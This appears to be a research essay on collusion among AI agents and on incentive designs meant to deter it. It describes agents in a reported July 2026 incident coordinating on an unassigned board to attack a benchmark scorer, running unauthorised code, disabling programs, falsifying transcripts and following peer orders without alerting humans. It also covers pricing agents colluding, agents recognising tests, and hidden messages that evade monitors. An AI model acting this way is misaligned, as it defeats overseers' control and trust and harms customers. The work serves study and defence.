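A plan with a veto period is closer to a conditional commitment, because the agent promises to hold back if anyone objects. One agent asked whether to email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But the rule is easy to abuse because it treats silence as consent. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes plan, received none and went ahead.

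On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures are a useful first step towards commitment, because agents have little reason to trust a promise that anyone could have posted in someone else's name. However, signatures show only that messages came from the holder of the same key. They don't identify the holder or make the sender keep its word, as a commitment device would. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

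Binding promises would have mattered most for the risky experiments, where a volunteer had a reason to back out. One agent agreed to sacrifice its run, then tried to delay by two hours. Nothing but persuasion held it to its promise, and another agent urged it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against it but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and it apparently did.

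### Were the sacrifices irrational?

It is tempting to call these sacrifices irrational, since an agent trained to pass tests was giving up its chance to pass. Whether they were depends on how large that chance was. Let passing be worth 1 to the agent. Let $p$ be its chance of passing if it carries on with its task, and $r$ its chance if it runs the experiment. Suppose the experiment is expected to produce $B$ extra passes among other agents, and the agent values each of those at $w$. Volunteering is better if

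$$wB > p - r.$$

Suppose the experiment has a one in ten chance of success, and success would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by 10 percentage points each. Then $B$ is 3. If the volunteer has a 1 percent chance of passing and the experiment would reduce it to zero, volunteering is better when $w$ is above 1/300. If the volunteer instead had a 50 percent chance of passing, $w$ would have to be above 1/6.

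A purely selfish agent has a $w$ of zero. If it is certain to fail either way, it neither loses nor gains anything by making the sacrifice, so it has no reason to volunteer. Certain failure therefore doesn't explain the sacrifice by itself, but even a very slight concern for others, or a slight tendency to do as asked, would then be enough to make an agent volunteer.

For some experiments, $r$ may even have been higher than $p$. Several agents tried to disable the program they were supposed to break into, hoping that the system would replace it with an easier one. If this had worked, the volunteer might have passed too, so an agent with an impossible task could reasonably take that gamble for selfish reasons.

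The agents' reasoning fits this calculation fairly well. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer too early. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which thought it would probably pass, dropped a risky experiment. It put the possible gain below 5 percent and the risk of failure at perhaps more than 20 percent.

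These beliefs were wrong. An agent with the correct answer could have submitted it and passed, so its true $p$ was close to 1. The other agents could have done the same, so $B$ was close to zero. The sacrifices were a waste under the real payoffs, but given what the agents believed, many of the sacrifices meant giving up very little.

### Why the agents cooperated

**A shared goal** explains much of the behaviour. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. A way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent with such a task, and one agent's success didn't lower another's score. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned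 helping peers or the group.

But agents with a shared goal also have a reason to let others do the work. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task, and explicit trades were rare. The shared goal alone can't explain the agents' sacrifices, though it can explain why they joined the attack.

OpenAI attributes the start of the communication to **training to collaborate**. The unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI didn't intend separate runs to communicate during most of this training, but some did, and training sometimes rewarded the result. OpenAI found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but that serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Other kinds of cheating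 also rose, so the trend doesn't show that collaboration training was the cause.

A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, suggests that agents learned to sacrifice themselves because training rewarded whole teams. A commenter objects that companies usually reward a model for its own answer. Training on multi-agent tasks makes the suggestion more plausible, but it still depends on whether the agents in those tasks shared a reward, which we don't know.

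**Obedience to peers** clearly played some part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In the sample of 100, a quarter had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, but most had no order to obey. Agents also broke holds, and a few refused to take part in the attack.

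**A disposition to help peers** appears in the transcripts. Agents called some of their actions altruistic and wrote about helping the "collective". *Liquid intelligence*, another forum post, objects that if the agents were helpful, they should also have helped the people running the company. This is a good argument that the agents weren't benevolent towards everyone, but they could still have favoured other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

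Training may have produced the disposition or the obedience, so it is compatible with either explanation. It would still be useful to know which one an agent learned, since a model that follows any peer's orders needs a different remedy from one disposed to help its peers succeed.

**Near-identical models** may have made cooperation easier, partly because copies understand each other well. Agents often understood messages that seemed to give too little context, and two of them independently invented personal mailboxes within about five hours. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that another, hidden channel helped the agents find the board. A simpler explanation is that similar agents with similar problems looked for help in the same place.

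*Liquid intelligence* proposes a second way, in which an agent expects its copies to choose as it does. Suppose 100 copies each have a 2 percent chance of passing, and one copy can raise the others' chances to 6 percent by giving up its own. Before anyone knows which copy will have to volunteer, a rule of volunteering raises each copy's chance from 2 to 5.94 percent, so even selfish copies would agree to it. Once a copy is chosen, though, it loses its 2 percent and gets nothing back, so it also has to stick to a rule that no longer benefits it.

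There is much less evidence for this second way. None of the seven motives in the analysis of 100 agents was an expectation that copies would choose alike. Shared habits are easy to mistake for reasoning about copies, as in the experiments that told models how similar they were to their opponents.

The shared goal probably explains most of the cooperation, while the sacrifices seem to have required both low stakes and some willingness to help or obey. The transcripts don't show how much each of these two conditions mattered, partly because the recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. Most volunteers would therefore have been agents that expected to fail, even if every agent had obeyed every request.

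### Limits of the evidence

All of this happened at one laboratory and mostly with one model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and locked away. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it gave them by searching for agents that had used the main board, so the investigators had no comparison group of agents that never found it. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents built on that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully.

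The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly allowed only the intended method.

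The incident is also weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the agents without its usual safeguards and gave some of them far more computing power than its customers get. In later tests, the company's normal software and instructions reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers have reproduced the first step, in which agents start using a channel that nobody assigned to them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) put 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers on an offline network. One configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for them to start coordinating. When the line listed a different service instead, none of the 70 posted. Because these agents were Claude models, OpenAI's training can't be the only cause of this behaviour.

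Small changes to the instructions can also greatly affect how often agents coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents shared a storage space without being told that others could use it. One model coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds when its instructions included a routine reminder to check its workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 without the reminder. An experiment on motives should therefore show every agent the board directly, or it will mostly measure which agents happened to look.

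The next step would be to offer agents a chance to help others at some cost to themselves. Harmless puzzles on an offline network would do. Each explanation suggests something to vary:

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared goal** | Whether a discovery would help the agent's own task | Agents help mainly when it would |
| **Little to lose** | The chance of passing that a volunteer gives up | Fewer volunteer as that chance rises |
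| **Training to collaborate** | Whether the same base model trains on team tasks, and whether the team shares a reward | More volunteer after team training |
| **Obedience to peers** | Whether a peer gives an order, makes a request or only states the facts | Many more volunteer after an order |
| **Disposition to help peers** | Who benefits: other agents, people or nobody | Agents volunteer without an order when other agents benefit |
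| **Reasoning about copies** | Whether the others are copies, and whether the agent is told so | The description matters even when the real partners stay the same |

Researchers should choose at random which agents are asked to volunteer, to remove the bias that the recruiters introduced. They should also make sure that agents believe the stated chances, for instance by showing them how earlier runs ended. The inequality above then gives an estimate of how much an agent cares about its peers. If agents volunteer until doing so lowers their own chance of passing by 6 percentage points, and the experiment is worth 3 extra passes to others, $w$ is about 0.02. If agents hardly ever volunteer without an order, but when ordered do so equally often however much it lowers their chance, obedience explains their behavior better than concern for their peers.

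Another useful condition would let agents report a task as broken and get full credit if they are right. OpenAI thinks the lack of a safe way to stop was a major cause of the incident. If agents with this option don't use the board, the impossible tasks probably caused most of the cooperation. If they report their own task and then stay to help others cheat, fixing the benchmark won't be enough.

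Agents on the same board influence each other, so we would learn much more from 50 boards with 20 agents each than from a single board with 1,000.

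## Designing incentives and information so that collusion does not pay

Suppose two AI agents have both broken the rules, and each can report the other or stay silent. With the standard payoffs, where silence counts as cooperation, each agent earns:

| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3 | 0 |
| **Report** | 5 | 1 |

If the agents meet once and can't read each other's code, the reward of 5 for reporting alone leads both to report. Each gets a higher payoff by reporting, whatever the other does.

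Now suppose the agents can read each other's code and both run CliqueBot, which here stays silent if the other agent is an exact copy of itself and reports it otherwise. If one agent switches to a program that reports, the two no longer match, so the other agent reports too and the switch earns 1. An agent earns 5 only by reporting a partner that stays silent, and CliqueBot never stays silent for a program that would report it. Raising the 5 to 50 would therefore give neither agent a reason to switch.

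Whether collusion pays depends on what each agent earns when both report. If the designer raises that payoff from 1 to 4, an agent that always reports earns 4 against CliqueBot, while silence earns 3. No cleverer program can restore the silence, because an agent can now guarantee itself at least 4 by always reporting. The designer's other option is to reduce what the agents know about each other.

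The reward of 50 could even do harm, because two copies that share a coin flip could take turns reporting and average 25 each. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might harvest rewards this way. A designer can prevent this by taking any increase in the lone reporter's reward from the other agent's deposit. The pair's total then stays at 5, less than the 6 they earn by staying silent. But deposits can't fund the reward for mutual reports, because each agent would be paying the other. That money, more than 2 per agent, has to come from outside.

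### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. If an agent can show CliqueBot and run something else, the lone reward works again, so a weak commitment device helps the overseer. The example also assumes that the agents have settled on CliqueBot, although mutual reporting is still an equilibrium.

The agents must also want the reward. An agent that values its partner's payoff at more than two thirds of its own would stay silent even in the base game, because $3 + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 5$. Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident gave up their own chances in order to help others, so the worry isn't purely theoretical.

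Finally, the example assumes that every report is true. Once the designer pays for mutual reports, two honest agents could accuse each other for the money. Suppose each accepted report earns a bonus $b$ and each rejected one forfeits a deposit $d$. Reviewers accept a true report with probability $a$ and a false one with probability $e$. If a false report affects its author's payoff in no other way, the designer needs

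$$1 + ab - (1-a)d > 3 \quad\text{and}\quad eb < (1-e)d.$$

The first condition makes a true report worthwhile against CliqueBot, and the second makes a false one unprofitable. Some deposit satisfies both exactly when

$$b > \frac{2(1-e)}{a-e}.$$

With perfect reviewers, this is the bonus of 2 from the example. If they accept 90 percent of true reports and 20 percent of false ones, the bonus must exceed about 2.3. If they accept 60 percent of true reports and 50 percent of false ones, it must exceed 10, and the deposit must be at least as large as the bonus. If they can't tell true reports from false ones at all, no bonus works.

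### Limiting what agents know about each other

Suppose an agent that switches to a reporting program has only a probability $r$ of alerting its partner. With a reward $T$ for reporting alone, switching pays if

$$(1-r)T + r > 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < \frac{T-3}{T-1}.$$

With a reward of 5, silence remains stable if the partner notices at least half of all switches. With a reward of 50, the partner has to notice about 96 percent. A bigger reward is therefore very effective when code-reading is slightly imperfect, but useless when it is perfect, so the designer should both raise the reward and make code-reading less reliable.

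Duclaux and colleagues treat what agents learn about each other as something the designer controls. In their simulations, full cooperation disappeared when transparency was below a threshold. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question how observable agents should be to one another.

Market regulators have for years limited what competitors can learn about each other. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others noticing in time. Idowu and colleagues also describe a European case in which container shipping companies signalled price rises through public announcements. The European Commission imposed no fine but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. For AI agents, the paper suggests delaying or averaging feedback about competitors, giving each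 agent a different partial view, and changing the names under which agents meet.

These measures also prevent useful cooperation. For example, the two hospitals from earlier sections could no longer check that neither agent was hoarding supplies. A designer who can tell useful cooperation from collusion could let the hospitals' agents read each other's code without letting monitors do the same. Hiding information won't stop copies of one model from behaving alike, and restricting messages may make it harder for an agent to report anything.

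### Mixing models

Using different models should make it harder for agents to recognise each other or settle on the same plan, but the evidence is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a simple learning program nearly ended collusion, but pairing a large and a small language model didn't help.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran a larger test, putting cheap models from four companies into a simulated market with four sellers. It covered every market of one model, every two-and-two mixture, and a market with one seller of each model, running each setup 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level.

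Mixed markets as a group didn't collude significantly less than single-model ones. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, increased collusion relative to the single-model markets, while adding Claude, which lowered its prices when its rivals did, reduced it. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling, though prices can still be high in a market that doesn't settle.

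These were small models with their reasoning turned down as far as possible, so the ranking probably won't carry over to stronger ones. The lesson that the particular mixture matters more than the number of vendors seems more likely to hold up. A designer would have to test each mixture and repeat the tests whenever a vendor updates its model. Mixing also forces some honest users to use a model that suits them less well, and different models may misunderstand each other on legitimate joint work.

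### Changing the number of agents

Any one member can expose a conspiracy by reporting it, so larger groups are less likely to stay silent if their members decide independently. If each agent stays silent with probability 0.9, two agents both stay silent 81 percent of the time, and ten all do so 35 percent of the time. But if the ten are copies that always make the same choice, they all stay silent 90 percent of the time. Ten CliqueBots that each check the source code of all the others stay silent every time.

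In markets, adding sellers also increases what they can gain by colluding. With the demand formula Lee used, monopoly profits are about 2.5 times competitive profits with four sellers, compared with 1.5 times with two. But adding sellers also makes undercutting tempting. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while three rivals hold theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. These opposing effects may help explain why Keppo and colleagues found higher prices with three sellers than with two, and lower prices again with four and five.

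Adding a newcomer that never learned the collusive arrangement may do more to disrupt it than adding another copy of an existing agent. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until Free Mobile entered in 2012, then launched low-cost brands of their own. But extra agents cost money, and larger groups have more trouble coordinating on anything, including the fair division of supplies among the hospitals.

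### Shortening the interaction

Agents that can't read code can still keep each other silent by threatening to report in future rounds. Suppose each stays silent until the other reports, and then reports forever. With discount factor $\delta$, silence is stable if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-3}{T-1}.$$

If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, the agents expect to meet $1/(1-\delta)$ times. A reward of 5 breaks the silence when they expect fewer than two meetings, and a reward of 50 breaks it when they expect fewer than 24.5. Raising the lone reward therefore works against agents that rely on repetition, although it fails against CliqueBots.

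The best evidence comes from the pricing experiments, where sellers told to care only about immediate profit mostly stopped colluding. Idowu and colleagues suggest one-shot encounters, shuffled partners and regular replacement of agents. These measures help only if the new partner differs from the old one, since an agent that meets a fresh copy of its old partner may keep colluding. Replacing agents also clears their records, which weakens any penalty for past misconduct, and removes the repeated dealings that let honest agents build trust without reading each other's code.

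### Rewarding reports and punishing collusion

Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. In the European trucks cartel, as Idowu and colleagues recount, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other manufacturers paid €2.93 billion in total.

The paper describes a similar rule for pricing software, which Banerjee proposed in 2023. The regulator guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut a collusive price, but pays only if the other sellers cut their prices to punish it. Like paying more than 3 when both agents report, the guarantee protects an agent that meets retaliation. In Banerjee's analysis, the promise alone brings prices down, so the regulator never has to pay.

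*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme to deter collusion among robots and other physical agents. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the system uses colluders' deposits to reward whoever reports them. A reporter also puts down a deposit, which it loses if the report is false. In simulations and trials with real machines, the system performed about as well as it did without collusion. The smart contract that handles the money costs about \$0.30 to run.

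Liu and colleagues show that their scheme makes reporting the best choice whatever the others do. Reporting is also the best choice in the base game at the start of this section, yet CliqueBots still stay silent there. The scheme encrypts reports and hides who made them, which protects reporters from later revenge. But it doesn't hide the agents' programs, which CliqueBots react to before any report exists.

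Colluders can also deter reporting by requiring each member to post collateral $L$, which it loses if it reports. In the worked example, the bonus for mutual reports then has to exceed $2 + L$. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) studied competing contracts of this kind in cloud computing, where providers can use a smart contract to enforce a dishonest agreement. The client responds with a "traitor's contract" and locks up the reward in advance. A provider can join this contract only while the computation is still running, so it can't profit from the collusion first and then collect the reward.

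Penalties can work without any reports if an overseer can see the results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models choose how much of several goods to produce. A program checked for signs that sellers were dividing up the market and applied published penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. A ban in the prompt made no reliable difference.

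By contrast, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that fines had little effect in its pricing market, where a language model acted as the "warden". The profit score fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The fines may have been too small to deter collusion, since they took a few percent of profits, while collusion had raised profits by about 23 percent.

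Penalties that trigger too easily would also hit the hospitals' agents, whose orders really are coordinated. Rewards have another drawback, since an agent paid to watch its partners has less attention for its own job.

### How antitrust law treats explicit and tacit collusion

Competition law in the major economies bans explicit collusion, such as an agreement between rivals to raise prices. It mostly permits tacit collusion, even though customers may pay just as much. A petrol station can legally match the prices of the station across the street, and both can keep their prices high without communicating. European Union law also bans "concerted practices" that fall short of a formal agreement, but these still require some contact between the firms.

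One reason for this tolerance is that courts can't easily order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices. Another, which *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* emphasises, is that lawmakers have assumed people find tacit collusion hard to sustain. The experiments with language models weaken that assumption. People who fix prices also tend to leave emails or meeting notes. Pricing agents can reach the same result without messaging each other, and their written reasoning may not reveal it.

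Agents that read each other's code would make the distinction even harder to draw. Two firms could each publish a program that keeps prices high if the other firm's program does the same. Each program would be much like an offer, even though the firms had sent each other no messages. A court might well call this an agreement, but the cases below don't settle the question.

### Recent action in the United States and the European Union

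American enforcers have concentrated on software that pools competitors' private data, where proof of contact is easier to find. The Justice Department's main case is against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a federal court let several states continue their own claims. A senior official told companies to "know what data go into" their pricing tools, and to apply for leniency as soon as they find a problem.

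On 29 July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on a similar claim by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. The hotels allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that the court said using an algorithm isn't necessarily anticompetitive but found the claim of collusion plausible. The ruling allows the case to go ahead but doesn't establish that the hotels colluded.

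California went further with Assembly Bill 325 of 2025, which protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. This brings the law closer to covering two agents that never communicate, though plaintiffs still have to prove their claim.

In the European Union, recent enforcement has relied on existing cartel rules. In 2025 the Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up territories. This was explicit collusion between people. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in the AI agent sector in its advisory *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*.

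Antitrust law can also block cooperation that many people want. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down development together. The headline suggests that the administration suspected them of protecting their own position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission also doubted their sincerity. Officials face the same problem as an overseer of AI agents, because an agreement to slow down for safety can look much like an agreement to keep out competitors.

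### Certifying agents before they make market decisions

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes to stop looking for intent. Regulators would presume that a reasoning agent will collude, and a firm would have to show by tests of its behaviour that it competes. The paper doesn't design a full test but sets out what one should require:

- The test scenarios stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train for them.
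- The score depends on prices and profits, not on the agent's explanations. A low profit score isn't enough, because the agent must also price sensibly near the competitive level.
- The agent faces a range of opponents, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activations void it.

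The paper answers four groups of objections. Some critics doubt that simulated markets tell us much about real ones, a dispute covered earlier with the pricing experiments. Others say that software should be free to do what human managers may legally do. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is hard to avoid or prove, and that this reason no longer applies when software makes avoiding or proving it easy. The argument is persuasive for agents that collude reliably. Collusion is also more avoidable with software, because replacing a pricing program is much easier than making a manager forget a rival's price.

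A third objection is that courts can adapt existing law, for example by judging effects instead of intent. The paper argues that prices can be high for many innocent reasons, so courts would punish some lawful firms and miss some colluding ones. This is a real difficulty, but certification has a similar one. Testers can calculate the competitive price only in a simulated market, and an agent that passes there may behave differently in a real market, where nobody knows the demand formula.

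The last group of critics considers certification premature because they expect technical fixes or market pressure to solve the problem. The paper points out that firms profit from software that raises prices, so competition between AI vendors may only produce better colluders. It adds that later enforcement requires visible violations, and tacit collusion may not produce any. This reply is strong on incentives but weaker on technical fixes. The paper's main experiments used a small model, and its own tests found that instructions not to collude worked better on GPT-5.4. Adjusting the small model's activations also brought prices close to the competitive level, even with three sellers or a different price scale. The evidence therefore doesn't justify presuming that every reasoning agent colludes.

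Agents might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only during inspections. The paper suggests examining a model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test. Regulators could reduce the problem by using realistic scenarios and checking prices after deployment. They would also have to consider the cost to small firms, which may be unable to afford a new certificate every time they change a prompt.

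### Who can act when agents belong to different organisations

A certificate covers one agent, while collusion involves several, often with different owners. In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common authority exists over the agents:

| | Who sets the rules | What this means for collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation runs every agent | It can change the models, rewards and information itself |
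| **Federated governance** | Several organisations accept shared rules, as in an online marketplace | The marketplace can require controls and suspend agents |
| **Open environments** | Nobody has authority over all the agents | Controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action |

The framework discusses price collusion mainly under federated governance. Most of the failures it covers hurt the organisation that deploys the agent, which gives that organisation a reason to fix them. But collusion usually benefits the organisation at its customers' expense, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared agreement has to make the controls compulsory for every participant.

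Those controls include limiting agents to structured messages, logging those messages, and sharing monitoring data with the marketplace. Organisations can also test whether an agent behaves differently when told that nobody is watching. The marketplace would look for patterns that no single seller can see, such as prices that rise together, and could automatically suspend the agents involved. Under the framework, organisations should not train agents to avoid looking collusive in their messages, because the agents may learn to coordinate in less visible ways.

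In the framework's example, several retailers' agents learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. The retailers monitor their agents' written reasoning, and if it reveals this logic, they must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agents. If it doesn't, the marketplace can still notice the matching price rises and suspend the agents. The pricing experiments give little reason to rely on the written reasoning. Matching prices are a better signal, but sellers also raise prices together when their costs rise together. The marketplace should therefore check whether costs explain the change before suspending any agents, because otherwise it would sometimes punish honest sellers.

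The framework identifies who could act but doesn't recommend particular laws. Its largest gap is in open environments, where no marketplace can require reports, mix the models or limit what agents learn about one another. A public authority could still fine the companies behind the agents if it can identify them.

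## Judging whether these problems deserve priority

A funder who worries about collusion between AI agents could pay for a proof about DupocBot, an experiment with pairs of monitors or a lawyer to draft marketplace rules. The same money could go to safety problems that involve only one AI system. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI, compares projects by importance, neglectedness (whether someone would do the work anyway) and tractability (how readily the work would make progress).

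People who call this work high-leverage mean that a little of it could change many later multi-agent systems. Suppose a project costs $c$ and has probability $p$ of producing a usable result, which someone else would have produced in time with probability $q$. If $n$ later systems use the result and it prevents harm worth $h$ in each, the expected benefit per pound spent is

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)\,n\,h}{c}.$$

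Importance is $nh$, neglectedness is $1-q$ and tractability is $p/c$. For example, a £450,000 grant might have a 5 percent chance of success, an even chance that someone else would have done the work, and 1,000 later users. It would break even if success prevented £18,000 of harm per user.

Nobody knows these numbers for open-source game theory, but they show where supporters and critics disagree. Supporters expect $n$ to be large, because a rule in a widely used protocol affects every agent that uses it. Critics think $p$ is tiny, or that $h$ could be negative because the same result helps agents collude.

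### The case for priority

Critch, Dennis and Russell argue that present game theory is ill-equipped for agents that read each other's code, since even single matches between short programs surprise experts. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because Duclaux and colleagues have since determined the outcomes of most matches in their library, though it took a great deal of work. The surprises show that intuition is a poor guide to such agents, but they don't show that many real systems will contain them.

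A broader case comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguish three ways for groups of agents to fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

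| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Private information leads to deception or failed bargains |
| **Network effects** | A small change in one agent or connection alters the whole group |
| **Selection pressures** | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops |
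| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make credible promises, or can make credible threats |
| **Emergent agency** | The group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |
| **Multi-agent security** | Interactions between agents create new openings for attackers |

The taxonomy supports treating collusion and commitment as distinct problems, but it doesn't rank them above the others or estimate how much harm each will do. Hammond and colleagues thought researchers had neglected multi-agent risks partly because multi-agent systems were still rare in early 2025. That explanation quickly became outdated, as the scale of the July 2026 incident shows.

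The most persuasive argument for giving these problems priority is that they would remain even if every developer could solve alignment, in the sense of building AI systems that act according to the values and preferences of their principals. Two perfectly aligned agents can still end up in mutual defection, and two pricing agents can serve their sellers perfectly at the customers' expense.

Another argument concerns timing. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build communication protocols without much encouragement, because protocols make agents more useful, but to underinvest in tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. They compare the danger of lock-in to that in social media, where new platforms struggle to attract users even with better features. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from a philanthropic funder, similarly asks how overseers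 could detect a slide into bad equilibria before it becomes entrenched.

But setting a standard early can also lock in a mistake. Suppose a new protocol made every agent disclose its base model and prompt. This might help the two hospitals' purchasing agents trust each other, but it might also help two monitors recognise that they can rely on each other to keep quiet. Nobody yet knows how much disclosure is best. The timing argument therefore favours quick studies of choices that protocol designers face now over long theoretical programmes that might finish too late to inform them.

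### Objections and replies

**We may learn little about neural networks from toy programs.** Duclaux and colleagues accept that much work remains before their theory applies to realistic safety problems. How serious this is depends on the result. The proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself is of little use to an agent that can't prove anything about its partner. But the theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't depend on how the agents work inside, so it applies equally to a large language model and a ten-line program. Before paying for a theorem, a funder could ask whether it would still hold if an opaque network replaced the program.

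**Full transparency may never exist.** Hammond and colleagues wrote that mutual transparency "has yet to find practical applications". But cooperation in the simulations began well below full transparency, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says AI agents may be able to share some of their code or written reasoning. Written reasoning is weak evidence of what an agent will do, since it can show one plan and carry out another. The objection is strong for agents from rival companies, which have good reasons to hide their code, but much weaker for monitors within one laboratory, which may run on the same model and read the same logs.

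**Well-aligned agents might not collude.** This is plausible for monitors that all work for one overseer, because a monitor that fully shared the overseer's aims would report what it found. But overseers add a second monitor because they can't be sure of the first. Some evidence also suggests that good behaviour in single agents doesn't carry over to groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and software company. The teams achieved business goals better but followed their behaviour specifications less well. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

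*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews research of this kind and concedes that no study established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The failures Shen and colleagues describe also don't involve secret agreements or commitments. These failures are a good reason to test agents in teams, but only a weak reason to study agents that read each other's code.

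**Security engineering may take less effort.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The July 2026 incident fits this description, since better isolation would probably have helped more than any theorem. Hammond and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's view that designers can easily avoid collusion by restricting agents' communication, training data and objectives, but note that hardly anyone has tested whether safety schemes withstand collusion.

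Isolation can't solve the whole problem, because agents that trade with other companies have to communicate, and pricing agents have kept prices high with no channel except the prices themselves. Monitoring can also miss hidden messages. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got them past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the more capable one succeeded more often. A sensible funder would pay for ordinary isolation first and support research on the cases that isolation can't solve.

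**Research that helps agents cooperate also helps them collude.** One forum post states the difficulty in its title, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*. A commenter replies that collusion is as well defined as human values, because it is cooperation that conflicts with those values. That may be right, but the definition is little help to an engineer who has to write a collusion detector.

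The Cooperative AI Foundation's answer is "differential progress", or favouring abilities that improve welfare in many settings over those that are just as useful for deception or coercion. Hammond and colleagues suggest reputation systems as an example. An agent can gain a reputation for carrying out threats only if it accepts the losses from carrying them out and escapes punishment afterwards, so reputation should help honest agents more than extortionists.

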